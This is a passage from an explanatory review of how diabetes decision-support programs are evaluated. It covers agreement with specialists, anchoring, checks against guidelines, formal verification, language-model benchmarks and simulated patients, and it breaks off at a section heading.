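The same research group repeated the exercise with patients who measured glucose by fingerstick instead of wearing a sensor. Nimri, Oron and colleagues, in *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management*, gave 15 sets of records to 17 doctors from 11 countries. The doctors agreed with one another on the direction of change at 51.8% of points for basal insulin, 54.2% for the carbohydrate ratio and 49.8% for the correction factor. The program's advice matched theirs at 49.5%, 55.3% and 47.6% of points. Agreement was higher than in the first survey, although the doctors had much less data. Perhaps a few readings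 a day give doctors fewer small patterns to react to, but the patients and doctors also differed between the surveys, so the results can't show whether that is the reason.

The third survey, *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022), compared the dose changes recommended by 20 doctors with those from DreaMed's Endo.Digital for 17 people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. The program again met the noninferiority test for the direction of changes to all three settings, and its dose changes were consistently smaller than the doctors'.

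The program is cautious about the size of dose changes in all three surveys. In the first, some doctors proposed raising insulin by as much as 150%, while the program has built-in limits on each change. It also requires fewer low readings to cut a dose than high readings to raise one. In the fingerstick survey, two doctors' basal changes differed in size by 17.1 percentage points on average, and the program's differed from a doctor's by 11.7. For the correction factor, the program was no closer to the doctors than they were to each other (25.5 points against 23.9).

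Small steps protect against a bad recommendation, but they also delay a good one. If a patient's carbohydrate ratio should go from 15 g to 10 g per unit, which is 50% more insulin for every meal, a program that raises the dose by a tenth at a time needs five rounds. The fifth round comes a year after the first if the program is run at quarterly clinic visits, and 12 weeks after the first if the clinic runs it every three weeks. The value of a cautious program therefore depends on how often someone uses it, which a survey of one set of recommendations cannot measure.

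DreaMed had a large part in this research. Three of the 2018 paper's authors were its employees. One of them, Eran Atlas, helped to design the study, analyse the data and write the paper, and the other two collected and analysed data. Nimri and several other authors owned shares in the company, as did four of the 26 doctors who filled in the forms. One of the employees, Ido Muller, is also an author of the fingerstick survey. Shares seem unlikely to bias a doctor who fills in a form without seeing the program's answer. The financial interest matters more for choices about the test itself, such as using a generous margin or not correcting for chance.

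An earlier analysis of the first survey was less favourable to the program. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the program in 2018, and Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro* (2018) reproduces its decision summary. The summary describes 15 young patients and nine doctors from three centres in Germany, Israel and Slovenia, almost certainly the nine consultants from the same three countries in the published survey. With only these nine, the program's advice was generally similar to the doctors' on basal insulin and carbohydrate ratio but differed on the correction factor. The other 17 doctors came from a training course in Rome, and once the researchers included them, the program passed on the correction factor too. The added doctors may have given a better picture of normal variation. But a wider spread among doctors also makes the test easier to pass, and the published figures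 aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

DreaMed later submitted a similar survey to the FDA when it wanted to extend the program to people who inject insulin, according to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The program was also tested in ADVICE4U, a six-month trial with 122 patients.

### Asking doctors after they have seen the answer

In the three surveys, the doctors wrote down their advice before anyone compared it with the program's. In other studies, doctors see the program's answer first and say what they think of it. This is quicker and closer to how people use decision support, but it measures whether doctors accept the program's answer rather than whether they would have given the same advice themselves.

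One example is a German study of general practitioners and arriba Diabetes, a decision aid for type 2 diabetes that recommends how intensively to treat but not what dose to give. The doctor enters the patient's age and a score from 0 to 10 for other illnesses. Doctor and patient agree on scores for how much treatment burden the patient will accept and how much the patient cares about preventing later organ damage. The program adds the four inputs, giving slightly less weight to treatment burden, and uses the total to assign one of three treatment levels. For someone over 60, the lowest level aims only to prevent symptoms and allows an HbA1c up to 9.5%, and the highest aims for 7.5 to 8.0%.

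For *Assessing physicians' agreement and the completeness of the decision aid 'arriba Diabetes'*, Lindner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had 34 doctors use the aid in 152 consultations. The doctors judged its recommendation suitable for the patient in 87% of them. In 13 of the 19 disagreements, the doctor specified a preferred treatment intensity, with eight wanting tighter control and five looser. Only five of these 13 preferences would have moved the patient to a level with a different HbA1c target.

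This figure isn't directly comparable with the agreement that Nimri and colleagues found, which was about half as high, because the two measure different things. Doctors can find a plan acceptable even if they would have chosen another, and many patients have several acceptable plans. Some agreement was also built in, because the program started from the doctor's own estimate of the patient's illnesses, and the doctor could change any input and see how the recommendation changed. If the first result looked wrong, the easiest fix was to revise a score.

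The other concern is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Lindner and colleagues accept that the program may have influenced the doctors, and they had no control group to measure by how much. They argue that the doctors must have been thinking independently because they disagreed with the program in 19 consultations. Those disagreements are some evidence of independence, but a doctor who deferred to the program in every doubtful case and objected only when its recommendation clearly didn't fit the patient would produce the same figures. Lindner and colleagues could have settled much of the question by having each doctor write down an intensity level before seeing the program's. They also say that agreement may have been inflated because the doctors already used other arriba programs and chose which patients to approach.

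*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which doctors chose insulin doses before seeing the system's. The system, in use at a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, uses a neural network to predict doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that contributed most to each dose, such as yesterday's glucose or the patient's weight. Eight clinicians, four with one to three years' experience and four with more, worked through the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. In the first round they had only the records, in the second they also saw the system's dose, and in the third they saw the dose and the explanation. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each case.

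| | Records only | With program's dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Clinicians' confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Compared with the records alone, the program's dose did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy, but the dose with its explanation did. The gain came from the junior clinicians. The overall improvement of 0.25 units equals moving one dose in four a single unit closer to the specialists, which is useful but small. The difference between the dose alone and the dose with its explanation was not significant, so the study gives only weak support for the explanation itself.

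The order of the rounds adds to the doubt. Everyone saw the version with explanations last, after seeing each case twice, and no group went through the cases three times without help. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may have had a minor effect. They did not tell the clinicians that the cases were repeats, but a doctor may well recognise an unusual patient after a week or two.

Confidence rose at both steps for senior and junior clinicians, even though the seniors' accuracy hardly changed. A separate test on ten cases shows why that could be a problem. Without warning the clinicians, the researchers kept the program's real dose but shuffled the explanation so that it made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanation shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were the most easily misled. So at least some clinicians were reading and acting on the explanations, which is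 encouraging when the explanation is right.

Even in the main study, the explanations may not have been right. The first version sometimes made no clinical sense. One patient's lunchtime dose had dropped from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had then risen from 211 to 266 mg/dL (11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L). The explanation counted this rise as a reason to give less insulin. Specialists wrote rules to prevent such results, and the share of explanation items that a panel judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules constrain only the method that produces the explanation, not the neural network that chooses the dose. If the rise in glucose really did lead the network to lower the dose, the new explanation would hide that, and its agreement with specialists could make a doctor more confident in a dose chosen for a bad reason.

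### Are specialists the right yardstick?

For most insulin decisions, a specialist's advice is the best standard available before the patient takes the dose. Nobody can look up the correct basal rate for a 16-year-old, or test two rates on the same patient on the same night. A specialist's advice is also what the patient would otherwise get, if they could get any. Nimri and colleagues point out that patients see their doctor only every three or four months and that the number of specialists has not kept pace with the number of people with diabetes. If a program's advice is about as good as a specialist's and is available every few weeks, patients might benefit even though no single recommendation is better. Comparing a program with specialists should also expose gross mistakes.

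But agreement cannot reveal an error that the program and the specialists share. In the pump surveys, both worked from device records alone, without knowing about exercise, stress or alcohol. Suppose a girl's glucose falls low on the nights after football practice. Looking only at her sensor readings, most doctors and the program might cut her basal rate every night. They would agree, but her glucose would run high on the nights without practice, an error that one question to her would have prevented. Nimri and colleagues say that agreement might have been different with the patients' own accounts.

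Mistakes that doctors share are a bigger problem when evaluating programs that learn from doctors' decisions. He and colleagues trained their network on doses for hospital patients and then judged it by how closely it matched specialists, so a habit common to both sets of doctors, such as giving some patients too little insulin, would count as correct. They note that all the doctors in their study worked in China and may have had similar practices.

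Scoring is simpler when a panel settles on one answer per case, but that answer doesn't show how sure the specialists were. If two of the three would give 10 and 14 units and the panel settles on 12, a clinician who gives 10 is scored as 2 units off, even though one panel member preferred that dose. If all three said 12 at once, the same 2-unit error is a real departure from their advice. The Delphi exercise with the Thessaloniki system had already shown how much discussion can narrow specialists' answers, though nobody knew whether the narrower answers were better.

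Measures of disagreement can also miss the direction of an error. Suppose the person from the earlier example, whose correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, stays at 120 mg/dL overnight on the current basal rate. Adding 1.3 units over the night would bring them down to about 55, on the edge of a clinically serious low while they are asleep. Removing 1.3 units would leave them at about 185, slightly above range. If a doctor would have left the rate alone, the pump surveys count either change as a split, and the average distance in units that He and colleagues used is also the same for both. A program could therefore match the doctors' overall rate of disagreement while making most of its departures in the dangerous direction.

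The surveys' figures suggest that Advisor Pro leans the other way, with its small steps and quicker response to low readings. The researchers could have shown this directly by reporting the points where only one side wanted more insulin separately from those where only one side wanted less. They had planned to do so, but the paper's main table adds the two together.

Specialists can also judge advice, which is more useful than supplying an answer to match. Tudor had them assess advice without knowing whether it came from a doctor or the program. A panel working this way could rate each recommendation as good, acceptable, unhelpful or dangerous, and researchers could then compare how often the program and the doctors gave dangerous advice. Neither would be marked down for differences in style, and anchoring would be weaker because the panel would not know which advice was the computer's.

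Such a study needs more patients than any of these had. If the program gave dangerous advice for one patient in 100, a test on 15 patients would have a 14% chance of including such a patient. Nimri and colleagues collected 390 forms. With three doctors reviewing each patient, that many forms would have covered 130 patients and raised the chance to 73%.

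## How is advice checked against clinical guidelines?

Checking advice against a published guideline avoids one difficulty of using specialists as the standard, which is that they can disagree, because every evaluator works from the same text. Once someone has turned the recommendations into rules, an evaluator can score a program on any number of patients without paying doctors to review each case. Writing those rules is hard because committees write guidelines for clinicians, who use judgement to fill gaps, while a computer needs exact criteria.

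### From a recommendation to a test

The easiest recommendations to convert are those stated as numbers. KDIGO (2026), an international organisation that writes kidney guidelines, recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for adults with type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of 20 or more. SGLT2 inhibitors are tablets that make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, and they also protect the heart and kidneys. The eGFR is a blood test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, and is usually above 90 in healthy young adults. A programmer can write this recommendation as three conditions and one action, but still has to decide how to identify chronic kidney disease, because doctors diagnose it only when the damage has lasted at least three months, and a patient's record may hold a single test.

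Other recommendations need more interpretation. The American Diabetes Association released its current Standards of Care in December 2025, and Low Wang (2026) quotes several of the recommendations word for word in a set of lecture slides, *Standards of Care in Diabetes*. Recommendation 10.4 sets a blood pressure goal below 130/80 "if it can be safely attained" and adds that a systolic pressure (the first number) below 120 "should be encouraged" in people at high cardiovascular or kidney risk. Evaluators have to decide who is at high risk, what counts as safe, and whether a program that accepts 126/76 has broken the rule. Guideline Central (2025) lists a new kidney recommendation, 11.9, with exact thresholds for kidney function and urine protein, but the treatment only "can be considered". A program is consistent with this recommendation whether or not it recommends the treatment, so including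 the rule can only raise the program's score.

Once the rules are settled, the evaluator runs the program on a case and marks each piece of advice as concordant if it matches what a rule requires, discordant if it conflicts with a rule, or not covered if no rule applies.

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has had type 2 diabetes for nine years and takes metformin. She weighs 90 kg. Her HbA1c was 7.8% in two tests three months apart, her blood pressure is 138/84 and her eGFR has been about 48 for a year. Her urine contains 150 mg of the protein albumin per gram of creatinine (normal is below 30). A program advises her doctor to start basal insulin, 14 units injected at 10 p.m., and suggests nothing else.

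The glucose rules below follow *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, Bennett's summary for pharmacists of the current Standards. GLP-1 drugs, mostly injected, imitate a gut hormone that lowers glucose and appetite.

| Rule, as a programmer might write it | Program's advice | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| If HbA1c stays at 7% or more, strengthen treatment | Adds insulin | Concordant |
| If the patient has chronic kidney disease, include a drug with proven heart or kidney benefit, whatever the HbA1c | Includes none | Discordant |
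| If the patient needs an injected drug and glucose is not severely high, use a GLP-1 drug before insulin | Insulin first | Discordant |
| If blood pressure is 130/80 or more, treat it further | No advice | Discordant, by omission |
| (No rule on the hour of injection) | 10 p.m. | Not covered |

The program followed one of the four rules that applied, so its guideline concordance is 25%. The figure is 33% if the evaluator scores only the advice the program gave and leaves out its lack of advice on blood pressure, and 20% if the uncovered item stays in the total. Because the rules overlap, replacing the insulin with a GLP-1 drug that has proven kidney benefit would satisfy both the second and third rules and raise the score to 75%, but the missing SGLT2 inhibitor would still be an error under KDIGO's rule.

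The choice of guideline can affect whether advice is judged correct as much as the program does. *Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, gives the American Diabetes Association's usual HbA1c target as below 7% and the American endocrinologists' as below 6.5% where it is safe. If a patient can safely reach the lower target, advice to leave treatment unchanged at an HbA1c of 6.8% would meet the first guideline but not the second.

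### Proving that a guideline holds together

Scoring advice against a guideline assumes that the guideline is sound, but its rules might conflict, leave some patients without treatment, or prescribe two drugs where one would do. In formal verification, researchers write both the guideline and the properties it should have as statements in logic. They then use a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions step by step from stated premises, to check whether the properties follow from the guideline.

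*Verification of Medical Guidelines Using Background Knowledge in Task Networks* (Hommersom, Groot, Lucas and colleagues, 2007) checked the Dutch general practitioners' guideline on type 2 diabetes. The guideline had four steps, and a doctor moved to the next one if glucose stayed high. The first step was diet. The second was a single drug, either a sulfonylurea, which makes the pancreas release more insulin, for people with a body mass index of 27 or less, or metformin for heavier people. The third combined the two drugs, and the fourth was insulin, with or without tablets.

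Those steps don't explain why a drug should work, so the team added background knowledge about the body, such as the fact that metformin reduces how much glucose the liver releases. They wrote it all in temporal logic, which can express ideas like "from now on". They required that a treatment's effects not contradict one another, that it bring glucose to normal in the patients it is meant for, and that it use no more drugs than necessary.

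The proof for an overweight patient at the second step runs roughly as follows. Metformin lowers the liver's release of glucose, and in somebody with a body mass index above 27 whose pancreas still works fairly well, this brings high glucose down to normal. The guideline prescribes metformin for this person, so their glucose becomes normal. The team used KIV, a prover that a person guides through the argument. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008), in *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines Using Automated Reasoning Tools*, then moved the checks to two automatic programs. One of them, Mace, searches for an example in which all the statements are true together, which would show that they don't contradict each other.

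The proof's weak point is its second premise, that a lower release of glucose brings this patient's level to normal. A clinical trial would have to establish this, but the proof assumes it for everybody in the group, with no missed tablets and no side effects. The premises also divide patients in much the same way as the guideline's own steps, so the conclusion follows almost directly from them. The method seems more useful for finding gaps in a guideline. If a guideline gave one drug below a body mass index of 27 and another above it, a prover could show that a patient at exactly 27 gets neither.

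### Ten invented patients and three opinions

A program built from a guideline can still depart from it, and some tests would not reveal this. *Clinical Decision Support System for Diabetes Based on Ontology Reasoning and TOPSIS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes a drug adviser for type 2 diabetes developed with a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. The program sets an HbA1c target between 6.5% and 9.0% based on seven factors, such as life expectancy and the patient's motivation. It then uses an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and the relations between them, which the team filled from a 2015 joint American and European statement. The program removes every drug with a listed disadvantage that matches the patient's history and ranks the others by side effects and cost.

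An endocrinologist invented ten patients, and Chen and colleagues used them both to adjust the system and to test it. In a 12-question survey of three doctors who tried the program, it scored 73% for usefulness and 70% for satisfaction with the drug advice. Chen and colleagues then excluded the resident's answers, arguing that residents treat inpatients, mostly with insulin, while the system suits outpatients. The scores from the remaining two doctors were 87% and 85%, which the abstract reports. Based on the scores before and after the exclusion, the resident must have rated the drug advice about 2 out of 5.

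Chen and colleagues published the program's ten recommendations but did not score them against a guideline. Nine of the ten patients had a history of raised LDL cholesterol. The ontology lists raised LDL as a disadvantage of SGLT2 inhibitors, so the program ruled out the whole class for all nine, including two with heart failure and three with kidney disease. Patients with those conditions now have the strongest reason to take one. KDIGO cites 13 trials with 90,413 participants in which the drugs cut cardiovascular deaths or hospital admissions for heart failure by 23%. Much of that evidence came after the 2015 statement, so the team could not have encoded it. But even then, ruling out a drug because of any single disadvantage, whatever its benefits, was a poor reading of the guidance, and a satisfaction survey was unlikely to reveal the error.

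### An evidence gate for language models

A rule-based program's output is easy to score because it comes from a fixed list, but a language model writes free text, so an evaluator needs a way to identify the guideline's recommendations in it. Many studies ask doctors to rate the answers, but Farahani, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the check in *T2D-Bench*.

The tool is a knowledge graph, a database of items joined by labelled links. One layer holds general medical terms, drugs and side effects. Another holds rules from the 2026 American Diabetes Association Standards, each linked to a threshold (a comparison, a value and a unit) and a consequence. These rules include the HbA1c and fasting glucose levels that define diabetes, and the eGFR below which a patient should not take metformin. The last layer links lifestyle to laboratory results through chains of causes, such as short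 sleep raising the hormone cortisol, which worsens insulin resistance, which raises fasting glucose. The full graph has about 2.1 million items, and the part used for testing has 15,792.

Farahani and colleagues wrote 100 short patient cases and listed, for each, the labels of the rules or causal links that an answer had to contain. In their "evidence-gated" system, a checker looks for those labels before it lets an answer through. If any are missing, it sends the model a list of them for revision, then checks again. The team tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, so the scores have little bearing on current models.

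| Type of case | Cases | GPT-4o-mini passed | GPT-4o passed | Each passed after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis by threshold | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Drug safety in kidney disease | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| One lifestyle factor | 24 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| Conflicting lifestyle factors | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 67 | 100 |

The perfect score after the gate is nearly automatic, since the gate lists the missing labels and the model only has to add them. Farahani and colleagues present the score as compliance with their own benchmark (verification, in software terms), not as proof of clinical correctness (validation).

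The zeros are harder to interpret. In one of the conflict cases, a patient had a fasting glucose of 128 mg/dL, slept too little and ate too much sugar. GPT-4o-mini's first answer attributed the reading to both habits and advised cutting sugar first. It failed because it lacked four labels, including those for raised cortisol and insulin resistance. The revised answer included the cortisol chain and advised better sleep as well as less sugar. The revised advice may be better, but no clinician compared the two answers, and one glucose reading can't show whether cortisol was involved.

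The 46 guideline cases, which both models passed without help, are also puzzling because a model can't guess a database's private label for a rule. Either the prompts supplied the labels in those cases or the checker accepted something looser, and Farahani and colleagues do not explain which. If the prompts differed between the two kinds of case, the gap between 46 out of 46 and 0 out of 30 may have little to do with medical knowledge.

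Taken at face value, the results mean that the gate had nothing to correct in the guideline cases. All 35 of GPT-4o-mini's revisions concerned lifestyle links, where the graph reflects its makers' choices rather than the Standards' thresholds. The 23 kidney-safety cases, all answered correctly, are a small sample. If they were chosen at random, a model that gave unsafe advice in one out of eight such cases would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 23 correctly.

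### Checking a report before the doctor reads it

T2D-Bench tests whether an answer omits something it should contain, while the checker in *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks for unsupported content. Their system, from a Taiwanese hospital and several American universities, estimates a person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. For any patient the doctor selects, a language model writes a report with recommendations that cite the 2026 Standards. The system gives no drug doses.

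Before the doctor sees a report, fixed rules check its risk score, laboratory values, trends over the past year and citation sources against the underlying data. A fifth check uses a language model to judge whether the cited passage supports the recommendation. The checks flag problems but do not block or rewrite the report, and the doctor can accept or override each flag.

To test the four fixed checks, Shueh and colleagues planted 12 errors, such as a report of rising glucose when the record showed it was stable. The checks flagged all 12 errors and none of the 12 clean reports. With three errors per check, a check that missed one error in five would still catch all three about half the time. For the fifth check, they wrote 20 supported and 20 unsupported claims. The model flagged 16 of the unsupported claims and none of the supported ones, and gave the same verdicts on three runs.

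In three of the four misses, the model had answered "uncertain" and the software counted this as a pass. Counting it as a flag would have caught 19 of 20, though it might also have caused some false alarms. Passing these answers is questionable for a safety check, because when everything passes, the panel collapses under a heading such as "Verified", and a doctor would see an unsupported recommendation marked as approved. The same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, writes the reports and judges them, so it may make the same errors in both tasks. Shueh and colleagues say that their invented cases cannot establish reliability in a clinic.

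Even a perfect checker could miss bad advice. A recommendation can match its cited passage exactly and still be wrong for the patient, and the advice can leave out the most important recommendation. In a separate test on 49 questions, the system's search found about 75% of the relevant passages among its first five results. When the search misses the right passage, the checker can compare the advice only with the passages that were retrieved.

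### Where the guideline has no answer, or a new one

Guidelines are least specific about insulin doses, where errors do harm fastest. For basal insulin in type 2 diabetes, the American Diabetes Association has long suggested starting at 10 units a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram. For the 90 kg woman, the weight-based range is 9 to 18 units, so both her 14 units and a dose a third smaller would pass. For mealtime insulin, guidelines usually give only a target glucose, which can't be checked until hours after the injection. The 6.5-unit lunchtime dose from the bolus example therefore can't be judged right or wrong against any guideline. This is probably why guideline tests concentrate on diagnosis and the choice of drug, and why they reveal so little about dosing programs.

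Even where guidelines give definite advice, that advice changes over time. Diabetes & Primary Care's *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (2025) describes the American Standards as "living guidelines", with updates during the year and a full revision each January. They now run to 377 pages, up from 135 in 2017, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*.

The clearest recent case is the joint American and European report on type 2 diabetes, published in October 2026. For years the standard scheme was metformin first, then a second drug if HbA1c was still above target after three months. The 2022 joint report had already stopped treating metformin as the default, according to Medicine Matters. Gesund.at's *Typ-2-Diabetes ganzheitlich behandeln* (2026) summarises the new report as advising doctors to consider SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 drugs much earlier, possibly from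 diagnosis, and to consider combining the two early on for people with cardiovascular disease, heart failure or chronic kidney disease. Bellini (2026) writes in *Diabetes Dialogue* that these drugs now occupy "a position metformin once held" in the report's treatment chart.

A program whose rules still follow the old scheme would recommend metformin for a newly diagnosed man with heart failure and an HbA1c of 7.2%. If his HbA1c fell to 6.6% after three months, he would meet the target and the program would suggest nothing more. Under the 2026 report, however, his doctor should have considered two other drugs from the start because of his heart failure. The program applies its rules correctly, so it would pass every test its developers wrote from those same rules.

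Changing a number in the program would not repair it either. The old rules depend on HbA1c and the new ones on organ disease, so the program needs information on the heart and kidneys that it may never have collected. The 2007 Dutch proof is still logically valid, but it is also out of date because it concerns a guideline that gave slimmer patients a sulfonylurea first. A system that looks up guideline text, such as DIASENTINEL, is easier to update because its developers can replace the text, but someone still has to revise its fixed thresholds by hand.

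Guidelines from the same year can differ too. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) revised its advice in February 2026, and *NICE 2026 Updates Type 2 Diabetes Care* (Dhingra, 2026) reports that the first treatment for people without other relevant illnesses is now metformin plus an SGLT2 inhibitor. A concordance score therefore means little without the guideline's name and date. Evaluators scoring old records should use the version in force when the doctor made the decision.

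### When departing from a guideline is good care

Guidelines allow for departures from their recommendations. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2026) includes a notice that its recommendations are not mandatory and that professionals should weigh them alongside each patient's needs, preferences and values. The American blood pressure goal is accompanied by recommendation 10.3, under which doctor and patient set the individual goal together. If the woman in the example understands the benefits of a GLP-1 drug and declines it because an earlier one made her vomit for weeks, insulin may be the right choice, and the third row of the table should not count against that choice.

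Good care sometimes means less treatment. *Medication De-escalation in Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, notes that the 2022 joint report accepted reducing treatment in selected patients. Suppose a frail 81-year-old man who lives alone takes insulin, has an HbA1c of 6.4% and has fallen twice. Under a simple rule requiring an HbA1c below 7%, "no change" would count as concordant and a smaller dose as unnecessary, though the smaller dose is very likely safer. Bennett's summary gives a looser goal, below 8%, for older people with other illnesses, so a better rule would catch this case, but no set of rules will catch every such case.

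A patient's individual circumstances can justify departing from a guideline, but they can also be used to excuse a doctor or program that simply failed to act, a common problem called therapeutic inertia. An evaluator can distinguish the two by requiring a reason in the record before anyone sees the score, and by having clinicians judge the reasons without knowing the source of the advice.

The percentage of advice that matches a guideline doesn't show how many patients got the right advice. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a good reason for treatment outside the guideline. A program that always follows the guideline scores 100% but is wrong for those 10. A program that departs from it only for those 10 scores 90% and is right for everyone. A program that departs from it only for 10 other patients also scores 90%, but it is wrong for 20, because it is wrong for both groups of 10.

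## What can old records and simulated patients show?

Researchers can estimate how a patient's glucose would have changed if the patient had followed a system's advice, without giving anyone the recommended dose. They either simulate the patient with equations or study old records of patients who received similar doses. Checking whether the advice agrees with a specialist or a guideline doesn't provide this estimate.

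### Patients made of equations

A simulator tracks the glucose and insulin in different parts of the body and updates the amounts in small time steps. Suppose a virtual patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL just after lunch. If food is adding 3 mg/dL a minute and insulin is removing 1, glucose will be 122 a minute later. By then the stomach has emptied a little more and more insulin has reached the blood, so the program recalculates both rates. It repeats this step until evening. Researchers can rerun the same lunch with 2 more units of insulin and see how low glucose goes.

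The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, it has 13 differential equations (equations for rates of change) and 36 settings that vary between virtual patients. It has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Cobelli (2022), one of its developers, gives the adults' carbohydrate ratios as 4.6 to 21.1 g per unit of insulin, so a lunch with 60 g of carbohydrate needs about 13 units in one virtual adult and 3 in another. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator can run a full day of treatment in under two seconds.

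*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) reports that in 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control programs for automated insulin pumps. Developers still needed to run human studies. The simulator originally covered pumps, which deliver only fast-acting insulin. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the long-acting insulins that its developers later added. Researchers can now also use the simulator to test advice for people who inject insulin.

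The version that the FDA accepted underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Many studies used it before a 2013 update made insulin act more strongly at low glucose and added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, so for years developers were testing dosing programs on virtual patients who had too few episodes of low glucose. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) adds that, in both versions, a given meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast as at dinner. In real people, insulin sensitivity changes over the day, and a later version included this.

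The Virginia and Padova simulator also leaves out parts of daily life. It does not model illness, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that it does not model exercise. Its virtual patients take every dose and count carbohydrate perfectly unless a researcher programs them not to. In the bolus example at the start, entering 90 g for a 60 g meal led to a severe low, but a standard simulated trial of that calculator would not include that mistake.

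### A program that learned from virtual patients

In 2020 Nichole Tyler and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University published a paper on a program that learned to give dosing advice from simulated patients. The program gave weekly advice to adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin several times a day. The simulated patients came from the university's own simulator, which includes exercise and is based on data from 20 real people. The paper is a chapter of Tyler (2021), *Artificial Intelligence and Physiologic Models for the Management of Type 1 Diabetes*.

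For each simulated week, the team simulated the following week under every dose change on a fixed list. They kept the change that gave the most time in range, provided that glucose was below 70 mg/dL no more than 2% of the time and never below 54. If no change met those limits, they chose the one with the fewest lows. This produced 51,831 examples of a week paired with its best change. To advise a real patient, the program summarised the past week in 25 figures, found the 30 most similar weeks among its examples and suggested the changes that had worked best in them. The advice was then checked against rules written with physicians. The program could change basal insulin by 10% at a time and fast-acting insulin by at most 15% a week.

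The team compared the program with endocrinologists on 78 weeks of records from 25 adults. One of three endocrinologists reviewed each week. The program and the doctor agreed on 67.9% of recommendations (27.8% fully and 40.1% partly) and disagreed on 6.4%. Most of the rest were recommendations that only one of them made. For 16 of the 25 adults, the physician who advised them during the study also saw the program's suggestions, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

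Tyler concluded that the program matched the endocrinologists better than they matched one another, since two endocrinologists fully agreed only 41.2% of the time. This is true only of the 39 weeks in which patients had mostly followed their bolus calculator, when the program fully agreed with the endocrinologists 50.8% of the time. Over all 78 weeks, it did so 27.8% of the time. The 41.2% also came from different patients, who used pumps.

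Tyler's team also measured the program's effect on glucose, in two simulators and in a small study of real people.

| Who followed the advice | For how long | Time in range before | Time in range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 virtual patients, Oregon simulator | 12 weeks | 59.5% | 79.8% |
| 100 virtual adults, Virginia and Padova simulator | 52 weeks | 75.1% | 81.8% |
| 16 real adults | 4 weeks | 55.3% | 49.1% |

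The biggest improvement, about 20 percentage points, came in the simulator that had supplied the training examples. The 29 patients were new to the program, but they followed the same equations as the 70 it had learned from. On the other simulator, where the virtual adults started with better control, the gain was about 7 percentage points.

The real adults had fewer lows, 0.64 a day in the last week compared with 0.86 in the first, but their average glucose rose from 172 to 186 mg/dL. Taking less insulin would explain both changes. Tyler argued that the program was cautious at first and that gains in time in range would take about 12 weeks to appear. That may be right, since many virtual patients also lost time in range in the first four weeks. But the virtual patients' average time in range still rose slightly, while the real adults' fell. The human study had no control group and ended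 before the gains were expected, so it can't show whether Tyler was right.

To make the simulation realistic, the team gave the Oregon virtual patients different degrees of adherence to their insulin treatment and carbohydrate estimates that were wrong by up to 30% in either direction. But researchers can add only the mistakes they think of, and Tyler warned that simulated results may still be optimistic because virtual patients follow dose changes almost perfectly.

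Statistical tests on simulated patients don't show whether a result will hold in real ones. In the Virginia and Padova simulator, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 4.0% to 0.55%, with a p-value of about two in a trillion. This means the result would almost certainly recur in other virtual adults who follow the same equations. A researcher can make the p-value even smaller in minutes by adding more virtual patients, without learning anything new about real ones.

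### The dose that nobody gave

Tyler's team could simulate what every possible dose change would have done to the same patient in the same week, whereas a medical record shows only the result of the dose the patient got. Researchers use off-policy evaluation to try to judge a dosing rule from such records, even though doctors chose the doses by some other rule.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with similar records. Doctors gave 20 of them a high insulin dose, and 15 of those did well. They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 40 did well. A new program always chooses the high dose. The simplest method estimates the program's success rate from the patients who got that dose. This gives 75%, compared with the doctors' 55% across all 100 patients.

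The 75% comes from only 20 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. A larger problem is that the doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices. They might, for example, have given the high dose only to patients who were eating normally, because insulin without food can cause hypoglycaemia.

| Not in the record | High dose: did well | Low dose: did well |
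|---|---|---|
| Eating normally | 15 of 20 (75%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Barely eating | nobody got it | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| All patients | 15 of 20 (75%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

Among patients who were eating, the low dose did slightly better. For patients who were not eating, the records contain no evidence about the high dose, which could have been dangerous. More records of the same kind would narrow the range around 75% but would not correct the mistake.

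### Insulin after heart surgery

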